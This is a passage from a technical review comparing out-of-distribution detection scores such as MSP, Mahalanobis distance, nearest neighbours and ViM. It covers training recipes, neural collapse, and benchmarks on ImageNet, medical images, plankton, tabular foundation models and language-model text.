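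They also compress the features. The table shows the total variance of the features relative to TorchVision 2, and the FPR95 of two detectors with iNaturalist as the OOD dataset. The FPR95 values can be compared with one another, but not necessarily with those from other papers.

| Recipe | Feature variance | Maximum logit, FPR95 | ReAct, FPR95 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 4.2 | 30.6% | 16.8% |
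| MixUp | 2.4 | 57.7% | 40.5% |
| CutMix | 1.3 | 70.9% | 58.5% |
| TorchVision 2 | 1.0 | 77.5% | 88.6% |

ReAct caps large activations because, on ordinarily trained networks, OOD images produce a more uneven pattern of activations than ID images. Newer training recipes change that pattern. ReAct did much better than the maximum logit on the ordinarily trained network, but worse on the TorchVision 2 network.

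For networks with strong regularisation, Krumpl and colleagues recommend nearest neighbours, relative Mahalanobis distance or GRAM, which depend less on particular activation patterns. A small check on four vision transformers was consistent with this advice, as distance-based detectors still performed fairly well, while the performance of detectors that modify activations dropped a lot.

An average over 21 detectors can still mislead someone who plans to use only one, because a training recipe can hurt most detectors but help that one. The network with supervised contrastive training averaged 79.0%, ten points below the network trained with the original recipe. Yet Sun and colleagues had found that contrastive training greatly improved nearest-neighbour detection.

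### Tied winners on two architectures

In a study revised in November 2026, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also varied the architecture and the training data. They compared VGG-13, an older convolutional network trained from scratch, with a vision transformer (ViT) pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned. The training datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet, and a version of CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into 20 broad groups. They tested 22 scores, including MSP, energy, Mahalanobis distance and nearest-neighbour guidance, but not ODIN, plain nearest neighbours or deep ensembles.

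The near, middle and far groups are based on four distances between CLIP embeddings. Two compare distributions of images, and two measure how far images are from the nearest known class, one using the class's images and the other its name. For CIFAR-10, the near group contains CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, the middle group contains house numbers and two collections of scenes, and the far group contains textures and a third scene collection. House numbers are in the middle group because they had the largest distance between distributions but only a moderate distance from the known classes.

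These groups are based on distance in CLIP's features, which may not match how hard the pictures are for the classifier. A classifier that relies on texture can assign high confidence to a picture that is far away in CLIP's features, if the picture has the texture of a known class.

Instead of naming one winner, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier looked for groups of scores that their data could not separate:

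1. Rank the scores within each experimental run by AURC or AUGRC.
2. Use a Friedman test to check whether the average ranks differ by more than chance would explain.
3. If they do, compare every pair of scores with Conover's test.
4. Find the largest groups in which no pair differs significantly, and report the group with the best ranks.

One example compared six scores over 15 runs on detecting the errors of CIFAR-10 classifiers. GEN had an average rank of 1.7, a confidence output learned during training had 2.2, and MSP had 3.1. The learned confidence did not differ significantly from either of the others, but GEN was significantly better than MSP. The top group therefore contained only GEN and the learned confidence.

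Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier ran these tests without adjusting for the number of comparisons. When they added the adjustment as a check, every top group kept all its original members. The tests are therefore stronger evidence for including a score in a top group than for excluding one.

The most frequent members of the top groups were:

| Task | VGG-13 | Fine-tuned ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting wrong predictions | GEN, MSP, learned confidence | GEN, MSP |
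| Near shifts | Energy, maximum logit, nearest-neighbour guidance | No consistent winner |
| Middle shifts | CTM, fDBD, energy | Kernel PCA reconstruction error |
| Far shifts | CTM, fDBD, nearest-neighbour guidance | pNML, residual, ViM |

CTM is the largest cosine between an image's features and the weight vector of any class. fDBD averages the distances from the features to the boundaries with the other classes, then divides the average by the features' distance from the mean training feature. PCA reconstruction error closely resembles the residual, and the kernel version allows for curved structure. pNML estimates how easily the final layer could adapt to fit each possible label for the image.

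The study's OOD tests compared shifted images only with correctly classified in-distribution images, so flagging misclassified in-distribution images did not improve a score's result. On both architectures, softmax scores were the best at detecting wrong predictions but rarely the best at detecting new kinds of image.

Adding a middle group showed differences between scores that a near-far split would hide. For the ViT trained on CIFAR-100, eight scores tied in the far group under a two-way split. With three groups, kernel PCA reconstruction error was the only top score on middle shifts, while the residual and ViM were the top scores on far ones.

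### Neural collapse

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier explain these differences by the geometry of the features. As a classifier trains for a long time, its features tend to approach a very regular arrangement called neural collapse, which has four parts:

1. The features of each class shrink towards the class mean.
2. The class means, measured from the overall mean, become equally long and spread as far apart as possible. With C classes, the cosine between any two approaches −1/(C − 1), which gives an angle of 120° for three classes and about 96° for ten.
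3. The final layer's weight vector for each class points in the same direction as the class mean.
4. The classifier's decision becomes the same as choosing the nearest class mean.

Neural collapse describes the features of the training images. It differs from feature collapse, in which an unfamiliar image gets the same features as a familiar one.

The study measures the first three parts with eight numbers. One compares the spread within classes with the spread between them. Six describe how equal the lengths and angles are, three for the class means and three for the weight vectors. The last measures how well the weights match the means:

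‖W/‖W‖ − M/‖M‖‖² = 2 − 2 cos(W, M)

Here W contains the weight vectors and M the centred class means, and each matrix is treated as one long vector. A perfect match gives 0. The averages for VGG-13 were between 0.03 and 0.13, or cosines of 0.98 to 0.94. For the ViT they were between 0.85 and 1.27, or cosines of 0.57 to 0.37.

CTM works well under strong collapse because an ordinary image's features lie close to one weight vector, giving a cosine near 1, while an unfamiliar image's features are likely to fall somewhere between the widely spaced class directions. CTM also ignores feature length, which can distort the energy and maximum logit scores on far shifts. Suppose every weight vector has length 1. An ordinary image with features of length 10 and a cosine of 0.95 has a logit of 9.5. An unfamiliar image with features of length 25 and a cosine of 0.45 has a logit of 11.25, so the maximum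 logit rates it as more familiar, while CTM ranks the two correctly because it uses only the cosines.

Among the VGG-13 networks, the weights matched the class means least closely on CIFAR-100. fDBD did well there, perhaps because it measures distances to the decision boundaries directly and doesn't need the weights to match the class means.

The ViT's features still reflect its pretraining. A network pretrained on dogs, foxes and wolves may have learned features for all three, and fine-tuning on a dataset that includes only dogs may place all three inside the boundary for "dog". Scores that measure the part of a feature vector outside the main directions of the training data may then work better than scores that measure closeness to a class. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier call these explanations exploratory because they did not test whether changing the feature geometry changes the ranking.

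Across the experiments, networks with similar geometry tended to have similar score rankings. The correlations ranged from 0.37 to 0.70 and remained significant after controlling for classification performance. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan separately controlled the degree of collapse during training and found that more collapse improved OOD detection but worsened generalisation to shifted data. This is evidence that collapse affects detection, but it does not show that collapse determines which score performs best.

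### Predicting a shortlist without OOD images

If geometry predicts which scores do well, an operator could choose a detector without examples of the shift. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested this idea as follows:

1. Compute the eight measurements for each VGG-13 network and standardise them.
2. For each of the 22 scores, fit a logistic regression that predicts from these measurements whether the score belongs to a top group.
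3. Compute the same measurements for a new network, and shortlist every score with a predicted probability of at least 50%.

They then applied the regressions, without refitting, to 56 ResNet-18 networks. This required OOD tests on the VGG-13 networks but no OOD images for the ResNet-18 networks. Each ResNet-18 got one shortlist for all shifts, with about eight scores on average.

Regret is the AUGRC of the best score on the shortlist minus that of the best of all 22, so zero means that the shortlist included the best score. The table gives the average regret in the paper's AUGRC units:

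| Shift | Predicted shortlist | Random shortlist of the same size | Best fixed score (CTM) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Near | 0.93 | 1.46 | 2.08 |
| Middle | 0.88 | 1.38 | 3.56 |
| Far | 0.50 | 1.43 | 2.57 |

The predicted shortlist had 55% to 80% less regret than always using CTM. But this comparison favours the shortlist, because regret is calculated from its best member alone and the operator doesn't know which of the eight that is. Even a random shortlist beat CTM on this measure. The predicted shortlist had 36% less regret than random shortlists on near and middle shifts and 65% less on far ones, which is a fairer estimate of what the geometry contributes.

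The method did not transfer well beyond related convolutional networks. Random shortlists of the same size did about as well as the method's shortlists on 47 ImageNet models and on fine-tuned ViTs. The prediction failed on far shifts for classifiers built on self-supervised encoders. An operator with a modern pretrained network can't yet use these measurements to choose a detector.

### The "wrong questions" argument

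Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that no choice of score can solve the underlying problem. Their argument against using ordinary classifiers has five steps:

1. OOD detection asks whether an input comes from a different source than the training data.
2. Training rewards a classifier only for telling its known classes apart.
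3. The classifier's uncertainty therefore concerns which known class fits best, and not whether any of them fits.
4. Its features may also lack the information that would distinguish a new kind of object from the known ones.
5. A score computed from the classifier cannot recover information that the classifier has discarded, so some errors will remain whichever score the operator uses.

One example is a classifier of cats and dogs that is given an image of an airplane. The airplane looks like neither animal, but the classifier only learned features that separate the two. If it recognises cats partly by their pointed ears, a pointed part of the airplane could make it predict "cat" with high confidence.

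The steps above support the conclusion that the approach isn't guaranteed to work. This is weaker than the conclusion of Li and colleagues, who call the whole approach "fundamentally flawed". Experiments are needed to measure how often the scores fail.

### Uncertainty and unfamiliarity

Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so their label can be uncertain. Li and colleagues found that classifiers were much less certain about these photographs than about other ImageNet images. Scores based on logits separated the multi-object photographs from photographs of new classes with an AUROC of only about 60%. BROAD counts such photographs as a shift to be detected, whereas Li and colleagues count them as in-distribution.

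Classifiers can also label unfamiliar images confidently. Li and colleagues trained a small network on cars and trucks, and it labelled many dogs as trucks as confidently as it labelled real trucks. Logit scores from ImageNet classifiers did little better than chance at detecting pictures of striped textures.

Krumpl and colleagues' results allow a broader test. They measured how well each score separates wrong predictions from right ones, and how well it separates OOD images from ID images that the classifier got right or wrong:

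| Score | Wrong vs right predictions | OOD vs correctly classified ID | OOD vs misclassified ID |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MSP | 84.8% | 90.7% | 67.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 63.2% | 89.1% | 84.0% |
| GRAM | 50.0% | 89.7% | 89.7% |

The MSP results support the claim that softmax confidence is poor at distinguishing difficult images from unfamiliar ones. But GRAM detected OOD images equally well whether or not the classifier had labelled the ID images correctly, and it was no better than chance at detecting the classifier's errors. A score computed from a classifier can therefore detect unfamiliar images without measuring uncertainty about the label. GRAM also uses earlier layers, which may retain information that the logits lack.

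### What the features leave out

To test for missing information, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks. It reached 95% accuracy, but dogs had almost the same features as cats, which is an example of feature collapse. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%.

Such a collapse is unsurprising with only three classes. To test larger networks, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the networks' features to tell ImageNet photographs from OOD images. The classifier still could not fully separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs of other classes. But a linear classifier can miss curved boundaries that a nearest-neighbour or Mahalanobis score could use, so Li and colleagues go too far in calling the remaining error irreducible for any feature-based method.

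A model's features can also contain useful information that is hard to find. Li and colleagues used OOD images to choose how many principal components to keep, which raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten points on average. The components that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection of textures and nature photographs worse, so an operator who doesn't know which shift to expect can't choose the best ones in advance.

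Removing some irrelevant feature directions does not require OOD images. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier kept only the main directions of variation in the training features, which improved the Mahalanobis distance in 50 of 64 comparisons on convolutional networks. On ViTs, keeping only the main directions of the predicted class helped most.

Benchmark results also show that classifiers often learn more than the argument implies. In OpenOOD v1.5, several scores had AUROCs above 90% on far-OOD images. A network has to learn many features to separate 1,000 classes, and some of these also distinguish unfamiliar objects from familiar ones.

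The argument is more convincing for near-OOD images. On ImageNet-1K, the best post-hoc score in OpenOOD v1.5 reached only 78% on them. The argument may also explain why detection depends so much on the training recipe. If training doesn't reward keeping information about unfamiliar objects, a new recipe can raise accuracy while removing some of that information.

### Pretraining, outlier training and ensembles

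Li and colleagues agree that using an encoder trained on far more varied data generally helps. On ImageNet-OOD, at the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images, softmax confidence (MSP) also accepted 77% of out-of-distribution images with a ResNet-50 and 56% with a very large DINOv2 transformer (FPR95). But even with DINOv2 features, the linear classifier trained on both kinds of image had an AUROC more than five points below perfect.

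As with Ding and colleagues' encoders, some of the benefit may come from pretraining on the OOD classes. Li and colleagues tested 54 models and found much higher AUROC for those pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the source of the ImageNet-OOD photographs. This helps an operator only if the pretraining data also covers the objects that will appear in use.

Outlier exposure addresses the training objective directly. It adds a second term to the loss:

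loss = cross-entropy on ID images + α · cross-entropy between the predictions for outliers and equal probabilities for all classes

The second term trains the network to be uncertain about the outliers. It improved a CIFAR-10 classifier's detection of new classes on most datasets, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used as outliers. It also lowered the classifier's accuracy by more than ten points on images of known classes with a changed appearance, which is a serious drawback if the system should still recognise a blurred dog.

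Adding a class for "anything else" has a similar limitation. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network assigned bottles and cans to that class, but not hamsters and mice, which were more closely related to the known classes. Outlier training is therefore most useful when the operator can collect examples that resemble the expected shift.

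One objection to ensembles concerns the use of disagreement between models to detect unfamiliar objects. With unlimited in-distribution data, an ideal Bayesian model would become certain of its parameters, so plausible models would no longer disagree, even though unfamiliar objects would still exist. This objection doesn't apply to the gains from averaging the models' predictions.

### Generative models

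Li and colleagues argue that the ideal score depends on the density of the OOD inputs as well as the ID inputs, as the Neyman–Pearson lemma implies. A generative model learns only how common an input is among the training data, although this seems more relevant to OOD detection than what a classifier learns. In their example, ID values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and OOD values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the ID data ranks values by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 85.5%. Ranking them from low to high gives 92.1%.

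The second ranking works only because the shift is upwards. If the OOD values were centred on −2, its AUROC would fall to 7.9%, while density would still get 85.5%. The example shows that density is not the best score for a known shift, but it may still be a good choice when the shift is unknown.

Their experiment on real features is a stronger objection. They fitted Gaussians to the ImageNet features of a ResNet-50, then gradually replaced the estimated covariance with one that treats all directions equally. As they did this, the density fitted the ID data worse but detected ImageNet-OOD better. Ding and colleagues found the opposite with diffusion models on DINOv2 features, where a better fit went with better detection. Whether improving the density model is worthwhile therefore depends on the network that produced the features, as does the ranking of the simpler scores.

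## Results on medical, ecological, tabular and text data

The rankings from everyday photographs only partly carry over to other data. Distances between features work much better on some medical images than on ImageNet, but they fail on others, and on some kinds of text they score unfamiliar inputs as more typical than familiar ones. Results depend largely on whether a new class also looks different, and on whether the benchmark tests for detecting shifted inputs or wrong predictions.

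### Medical images from new sources

Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, compared 24 post-hoc scores on 14 medical datasets. They trained one classifier for each of three tasks:

- **MIDOG:** small crops from microscope slides of tumours, which the classifier sorts into dividing cells, lookalikes and everything else. The near-OOD crops come from other tumour types, some of them in dogs, and the far-OOD crops show cells from other tests with different stains.
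- **PhaKIR:** video frames of gallbladder surgery, in which the classifier identifies the instrument. The near-OOD frames show other instruments, including robotic ones in operations on pigs. The far-OOD frames show bowel polyps and eye surgery.
- **OASIS-3:** magnetic resonance (MRI) scans of the brain, which the classifier labels as healthy or as showing Alzheimer's disease. The near-OOD scans show strokes and tumours, or come from a CT scanner, and the far-OOD scans show the heart and abdomen.

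These are the AUROCs for near-OOD images:

| Score | MIDOG | PhaKIR | OASIS-3 | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MSP | 55.9% | 50.2% | 53.5% | 53.2% |
| ODIN | 61.4% | 41.8% | 59.5% | 54.2% |
| Energy | 56.9% | 40.2% | 49.4% | 48.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 61.6% | 55.4% | 97.7% | 71.6% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 52.2% | 67.7% | 71.7% | 63.9% |
| Mahalanobis, last features | 63.2% | 76.5% | 96.2% | 78.6% |
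| Mahalanobis, several layers | 91.8% | 97.1% | 99.5% | 96.1% |

Plain Mahalanobis distance, which came last on OpenOOD's ImageNet classifiers, beats every softmax and logit score here. It also beats relative Mahalanobis distance by 15 points, but trailed it by about 20 points on ImageNet. The number of classes may explain part of this reversal. With only two classes, as in OASIS-3, subtracting the second distance cancels every direction except the one that best separates the classes, so a scan that is unusual only in other directions gets an ordinary score.

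The several-layer result overstates the score's accuracy, because that version needs OOD examples to set its layer weights, and in this benchmark they came from the same near-OOD datasets as the test images. The score also relies heavily on changes in appearance. It was much less accurate on one MIDOG tumour type whose slides came from the same scanner and institution as the training slides, so that only the cells differed. It separated another type almost perfectly, but those slides came from a different scanner, institution and species.

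Gutbrod and colleagues also tested covariate shifts separately, and counted it as correct when a detector flagged them. They argue that medical training data are often too scarce for a classifier to cope with a new scanner, so a warning is useful. The several-layer distance had an AUROC of 99.2% on slides from other scanners and 100% on shifted brain scans, but only 65.1% on surgical smoke. The smoke often covered parts of the picture without instruments, and features representing those parts would have been of little use to the classifier.

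The supplement to *OpenMIBOOD* lists only 251 ordinary test images for MIDOG, 427 for PhaKIR and 181 for OASIS-3. With so few images, the 99% margin of error on a measured false-alarm rate is between 7 and 11 percentage points. Each task also has only one trained classifier. The 25-point average lead of Mahalanobis distance over MSP is still hard to attribute to chance, but a two-point lead would be too small to interpret.

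### Confident answers on unfamiliar surgery

Softmax scores did worse than chance on some of the surgical images because the classifier was more confident on unfamiliar frames than on ordinary ones. Among frames it labelled "grasper", its average confidence was 79% for ordinary frames and 94% for frames of robotic surgery. The features of the robotic frames lay mostly near the grasper class, which seems to have served as a default for instruments that fitted no other class.

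Confidence was also high on the images of bowel polyps, which the classifier tended to label "no instrument". That label is nearly always correct, since only ten of the 1,000 images contain an instrument, according to the supplement. The benchmark counts high confidence on these images as a failure, although a surgeon could accept the label without harm.

Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that feature scores do well on medical images because these images vary less than photographs and have fewer classes, which may produce more compact features. They did not test this explanation. Chest X-rays also fit this description, but Mahalanobis distance did badly on them.

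### New conditions in chest X-rays

The 2021 X-ray study by Berger and colleagues used two classifiers, each trained on two conditions. The first distinguished an enlarged heart from a collapsed lung, and its OOD images showed fractures. The second distinguished lung opacity from fluid around the lungs, and its OOD images showed fractures or pneumonia. The table gives the AUROCs beside those for CIFAR-10 with house numbers as the OOD images.

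| Score | CIFAR-10 | X-rays, first test | X-rays, second test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MSP | 93.9% | 67.8% | 45.8% |
| MSP, deep ensemble | 96.0% | 70.4% | 44.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 98.4% | 58.0% | 52.6% |
| Mahalanobis, deep ensemble | 98.7% | 59.6% | 53.7% |
| ODIN | 96.4% | 84.1% | 86.2% |
| ODIN, perturbation only | 96.8% | 84.1% | 86.5% |
| ODIN, temperature only | 95.1% | 67.8% | 44.4% |

Mahalanobis distance ranked first on CIFAR-10 but last on the first X-ray test. The ensembles helped little, and averaging softmax outputs made detection slightly worse on the second X-ray test. ODIN performed far better than the other methods on both X-ray tests, and the second test confirms that the gain came from its input perturbation rather than its temperature scaling.

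Berger and colleagues first suspected that the X-ray network had too many features for Mahalanobis distance, since the layer they used had 401,408 values, compared with 40,960 for CIFAR-10. They reduced the number by keeping only the largest value in each small patch, but every reduced version did worse than the original. Plots of the features suggested a different cause, as the two known conditions were poorly separated and the fractures overlapped with them.

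All these X-rays come from one collection, so those showing a fracture do not also differ in scanner or stain. The distance therefore has to detect the condition itself, as with the MIDOG tumour type from the familiar scanner. In OpenMIBOOD, by contrast, most near-OOD images differ in both appearance and content.

ODIN's success on the two X-ray tests also didn't carry over to OpenMIBOOD, where its average of 54.2% is barely above MSP's. Those tests are therefore weak grounds for choosing ODIN for other medical images.

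### Catching wrong diagnoses

Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, measured how well a score detects the classifier's mistakes. They used chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions, fluorescence microscopy of cells, and CT slices of lung nodules. They tested each classifier on ordinary images and under several shifts, including blur, noise, changed brightness, images from other clinical sites or laboratory batches, and unseen variants of a disease.

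Besides MSP and entropy, they tested Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network several times with random units switched off and averages the results. They also tested methods that train a network to output its own confidence, including ConfidNet and one by DeVries and Taylor. The table shows AURC in percent (lower is better) for four of the shifts.

| Score | X-rays, other sites | Cells, other batches | Lung nodules, new variants | Skin lesions, new variants |
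|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MSP | 23.1 | 32.4 | 12.1 | 49.3 |
| MSP with Monte Carlo dropout | 22.1 | 31.8 | 11.5 | 49.3 |
| ConfidNet | 22.8 | 61.9 | 15.7 | 51.1 |
| DeVries and Taylor | 23.5 | 51.4 | 20.2 | 45.5 |

No published alternative beat MSP across all the sources of failure, though averaging with dropout usually improved it a little and gave the best results overall. On skin lesions, dropout changed none of the published figures, so it may have had almost no effect on that network. When another method did beat MSP, its advantage depended on the data. DeVries and Taylor's method was the best on skin images from one hospital but did poorly on those from another. On chest X-rays, dropout improved results when the images were too bright and worsened them when they were too dark.

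MSP's position here is compatible with its poor results in OpenMIBOOD, because a score can be perfect at detecting errors and no better than chance at detecting shift, or the reverse. Suppose a classifier makes ten errors on 100 scans from its usual scanner and ten on 100 scans from a new one. A score that is high only for the 20 errors has an AUROC of 100% for detecting errors and 50% for detecting the shift. A score that is high for every scan from the new scanner and low for all the others has an AUROC of 50% for errors and 100% for the shift.

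The two studies also tested different scores. Bungert and colleagues included no feature distances or deep ensembles, so they didn't compare MSP with the top scores in OpenMIBOOD. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) did include scores based on intermediate representations, and found that none of its advanced scores consistently beat softmax confidence across medical datasets, but it didn't test shifted images. It is still unclear whether a feature distance would catch more errors than MSP on scans from a new hospital. The answer probably depends on how much the new scans reduce the classifier's accuracy.

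Even MSP, the best of these scores, had an AURC of 49.3% on new variants of skin lesions, which means that about half the accepted answers were wrong, averaged over all levels of coverage. Bungert and colleagues conclude that none of the systems is reliable enough for high-stakes medical use.

### Plankton

Marine biologists use underwater cameras to count plankton, but these cameras also photograph bubbles, debris and species outside the training set. In *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition*, Han, He and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from 92 categories of images taken in Daya Bay, China. They trained classifiers on 54 categories and used 26 other kinds of organism as near-OOD and 12 categories such as bubbles, particles and body fragments as far-OOD. A second far-OOD test used unrelated datasets such as CIFAR-10, house numbers and textures.

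One study tested 22 scores on nine networks, each trained three times, and reported each score's results on the network where it performed best. ViM, which uses both logits and features, had the best results overall.

| Score | Near-OOD organisms | Bubbles and particles | Unrelated images |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MSP | 94.4% | 93.5% | 87.6% |
| ODIN | 94.2% | 92.7% | 96.8% |
| Energy | 94.7% | 87.5% | 94.1% |
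| Nearest neighbours | 94.9% | 95.2% | 98.1% |
| Mahalanobis | 93.4% | 96.7% | 99.98% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 94.5% | 94.1% | 98.6% |
| ViM | 96.3% | 97.6% | 99.97% |

These results are closer to those on photographs than the medical results are. Feature distances clearly perform best on unrelated images, but MSP and energy do about as well on new organisms. Mahalanobis distance is nearly perfect on unrelated images but comes last of these seven scores on new organisms. The first two columns are more useful to an operator in Daya Bay, where the cameras won't encounter unrelated images such as house numbers.

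The table reports each score on its best network, so the differences between scores are harder to interpret, and a biologist who runs one network can't expect to get every figure. Energy's best network was a vision transformer in the far-OOD tests and a DenseNet-121 in the near-OOD test. Han and colleagues chose the far-OOD network by its average over bubbles and unrelated images, so energy might have done better on bubbles with a different network. The transformer was also the least accurate of the nine classifiers, at 90.5% compared with about 95% or more for the rest.

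This study reports FPR95 under both conventions, and the choice changes how the methods compare. When thresholds are set to accept 95% of the known plankton, Mahalanobis distance wrongly accepts 44.6% of the new organisms and energy 23.6%. When they are set to catch 95% of the new organisms, the two methods are nearly tied, wrongly flagging 21.1% and 21.5% of the known plankton. Han and colleagues prefer the first convention because images of the species they want to monitor are rare and valuable, and most of the rest is noise.

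### Tabular data: harmful and harmless shifts

Tabular foundation models such as TabPFN and TabICL take labelled rows as part of their input and predict the labels of new rows without further training. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) used 14 distribution shifts to test ways of detecting when such a model is about to fail. Seven shifts came from ordinary tables, such as income, credit and hospital records, and seven from images or text that another model had turned into rows of features.

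They call a shift harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points, a margin that allows for sampling error, and benign otherwise. Every detector used a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms on unshifted data. A good detector should raise an alarm on harmful shifts and stay silent on benign ones. These are averages over the seven shifts of each kind:

| Score | Alarm on harmful shifts | Silence on benign shifts |
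|---|---:|---:|
| MSP | 95% | 45% |
| Energy | 88% | 30% |
| Nearest neighbours | 86% | 14% |
| Mahalanobis | 64% | 13% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 65% | 61% |
| MMD, a two-sample test | 94% | 17% |
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 57% |

Nearest neighbours and the two-sample test detect most harmful shifts, but they also raise an alarm on most harmless ones. In one income dataset, accuracy was 9.4 points higher on the shifted data, yet MSP, energy, nearest neighbours, Mahalanobis distance and the two-sample test raised an alarm every time. These alarms are correct if the goal is to detect unfamiliar data, but they are false alarms for a bank that wants to know when to stop trusting its predictions.

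Nguyen and colleagues propose CALD, which briefly retrains the model's output layers to contradict their own predictions on a new batch while still labelling a set of known examples correctly. These aims conflict on ordinary data, so the error on the known examples stays high, but they interfere less on unfamiliar data, and the error drops. CALD compares that error with errors from 50 runs on ordinary data and raises an alarm if it is unusually low.

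CALD's lead over MSP is smaller than the paper's emphasis on comparisons with feature-based methods suggests. With TabPFN instead of TabICL, CALD detected only 77% of the harmful shifts and raised no alarm on 47% of the benign ones, which is no better than MSP overall. Nguyen and colleagues chose CALD's learning rate for these results using known shifted data, but they report that a fixed rate gives similar average performance.

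The harmful and benign groups also differ in data type. Five of the seven benign shifts come from ordinary tables, but only two of the seven harmful ones do, and the other five come from images or text. Of those two, one is in heart disease records, where Mahalanobis distance raised an alarm every time and MSP 74% of the time. The other is in forest cover data, where accuracy fell by 83.5 points and both scores always raised an alarm. The averages are therefore weak evidence of which score is best for harmful shifts in ordinary tables.

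All of these results are for batches of 128 inputs, which makes weak signals look strong. Suppose a shift raises the average score by 0.3 standard deviations. If the scores are normally distributed, the AUROC for single inputs is only 58%. The average of 128 independent scores varies much less, so a test on that average with a 5% false alarm rate detects the shift 96% of the time. A score that works well on these batches could therefore be almost useless for deciding whether to accept a single loan application.

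Without labels, a detector cannot be sure whether a shift is harmful, however refined its features are. Accuracy falls when more of the data comes from regions where the model makes mistakes. If a bank's customers shift from one group that the model handles well to another that it handles equally well, the features change but accuracy doesn't.

### Text: new topics and new classes

A similar distinction explains early results on text. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) separates the semantic features of a text, which help predict its label, from background features such as genre and style, which don't. For example, a film review and a restaurant review can express the same opinion in the same words ("best", "beautifully") but differ in background.

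The study compared MSP from RoBERTa, a fine-tuned text classifier, with perplexity from GPT-2, a language model fine-tuned on the same texts. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is, averaged over its tokens (words or pieces of words). If the model gives every token a probability of one in 20, the perplexity is 20. These are five of the 14 pairs of datasets, with the change in the classifier's accuracy where the labels still apply:

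| ID data | OOD data | Perplexity, AUROC | MSP, AUROC | Accuracy change |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Five news topics | Other news topics | 60.2% | 78.9% | – |
| Four kinds of encyclopedia entry | Ten other kinds | 75.4% | 88.8% | – |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | Business reviews (Yelp) | 98.7% | 57.5% | +0.6 points |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | Pairs from other genres (MNLI) | 96.7% | 75.6% | −12.2 points |
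| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | Pairs from another source (RTE) | 68.0% | 76.5% | −8.3 points |

MSP won on both pairs with new classes. Perplexity won on 11 of the 12 pairs with a new background, the exception being the last row. Background features are by definition equally probable under every label, so they cancel when a classifier compares the labels and do not affect an ideal classifier's confidence. A language model's perplexity depends on every token, so the background can outweigh the few words that indicate a new class, much as background pixels dominate the likelihood of an image.

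The classifier was as accurate on business reviews as on film reviews, so there were no extra errors for MSP to detect. Perplexity's 98.7% detection score would be a nuisance there if the operator only wanted to catch mistakes, because it would mean flagging many reviews that the classifier gets right. The SNLI classifier's accuracy fell by 12 points on the new genres, and perplexity detected those genres much better than MSP did. However, perplexity can miss unusual inputs that are repetitive, because repetition makes text easy to predict.

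### Feature distances in language models

A third option is to measure distances between a language model's internal features, as researchers had already done with smaller models such as BERT. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) tested LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion weights. With film reviews as ID and texts from other tasks as OOD, the smallest model had an AUROC of 99.1% with Mahalanobis distance, 90.5% with MSP and 36.8% with energy.

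Distance scores also beat confidence on new classes, where confidence had done better in the 2021 study. With half the kinds of banking request as ID and half as OOD, the 65-billion-weight model reached 95.1% with Mahalanobis distance, 95.6% with cosine distance and 82.3% with MSP. The comparison puts MSP at a disadvantage, because these models had no fine-tuning on the known classes and the score used only the probability of the first token of each class name. Still, the result suggests that density did poorly on new classes in 2021 partly because the study computed it from the text and not from features.

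How the scores compare also depends on the task. In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) took a model that summarises BBC news articles and tested it on other news sources, forum posts and dialogues. With scores computed from the model's output, the average AUROC was 63.8% for perplexity, 86.0% for Mahalanobis distance and 88.5% for nearest neighbours. For a model that translates English into French, the three AUROCs were close, at 72.3%, 71.5% and 74.4% respectively. Perplexity had the lowest FPR95 on translation, at 77.1% compared with 81.1% for nearest neighbours.

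Hofmann and colleagues attribute the difference to how many good answers each task allows. An article has many valid summaries, so the model can be unsure which words to choose even when the input is familiar. A sentence has fewer valid translations, so uncertainty is a better sign that something is wrong.

These distances use the average of a text's token features, which can hide unusual tokens. Suppose ordinary texts have one token at (1, 1) and one at (−1, −1), while unfamiliar texts have tokens at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both averages are (0, 0), so their distances are identical. Hofmann and colleagues replace the plain average with a weighted one, using learned weights that emphasise particular tokens. On summarisation inputs, their method had an average AUROC of 98.9%, compared with 88.4% for Mahalanobis distance, and needed only ID texts for training.

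Differences in text length can make a score look better than it is. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, tested several scores on a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B. One score detected spam messages with an AUROC of 91.9%, but this fell to 53.0% after Saghir matched the spam and ordinary messages by length. Mahalanobis distance still detected spam after matching, with an AUROC of 84.8%, when computed on features that track how the model's internal representations change from layer to layer.

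The same distance ranked toxic texts the wrong way round. On hate speech, it had an AUROC of 44.4%, while a linear classifier trained with labels on the same features reached 64.4%. The features contained useful information, but distance from the ordinary texts was the wrong way to use it. Saghir found the cause in a simple identity:

average squared distance = squared distance of the group's centre + spread of the group around its centre

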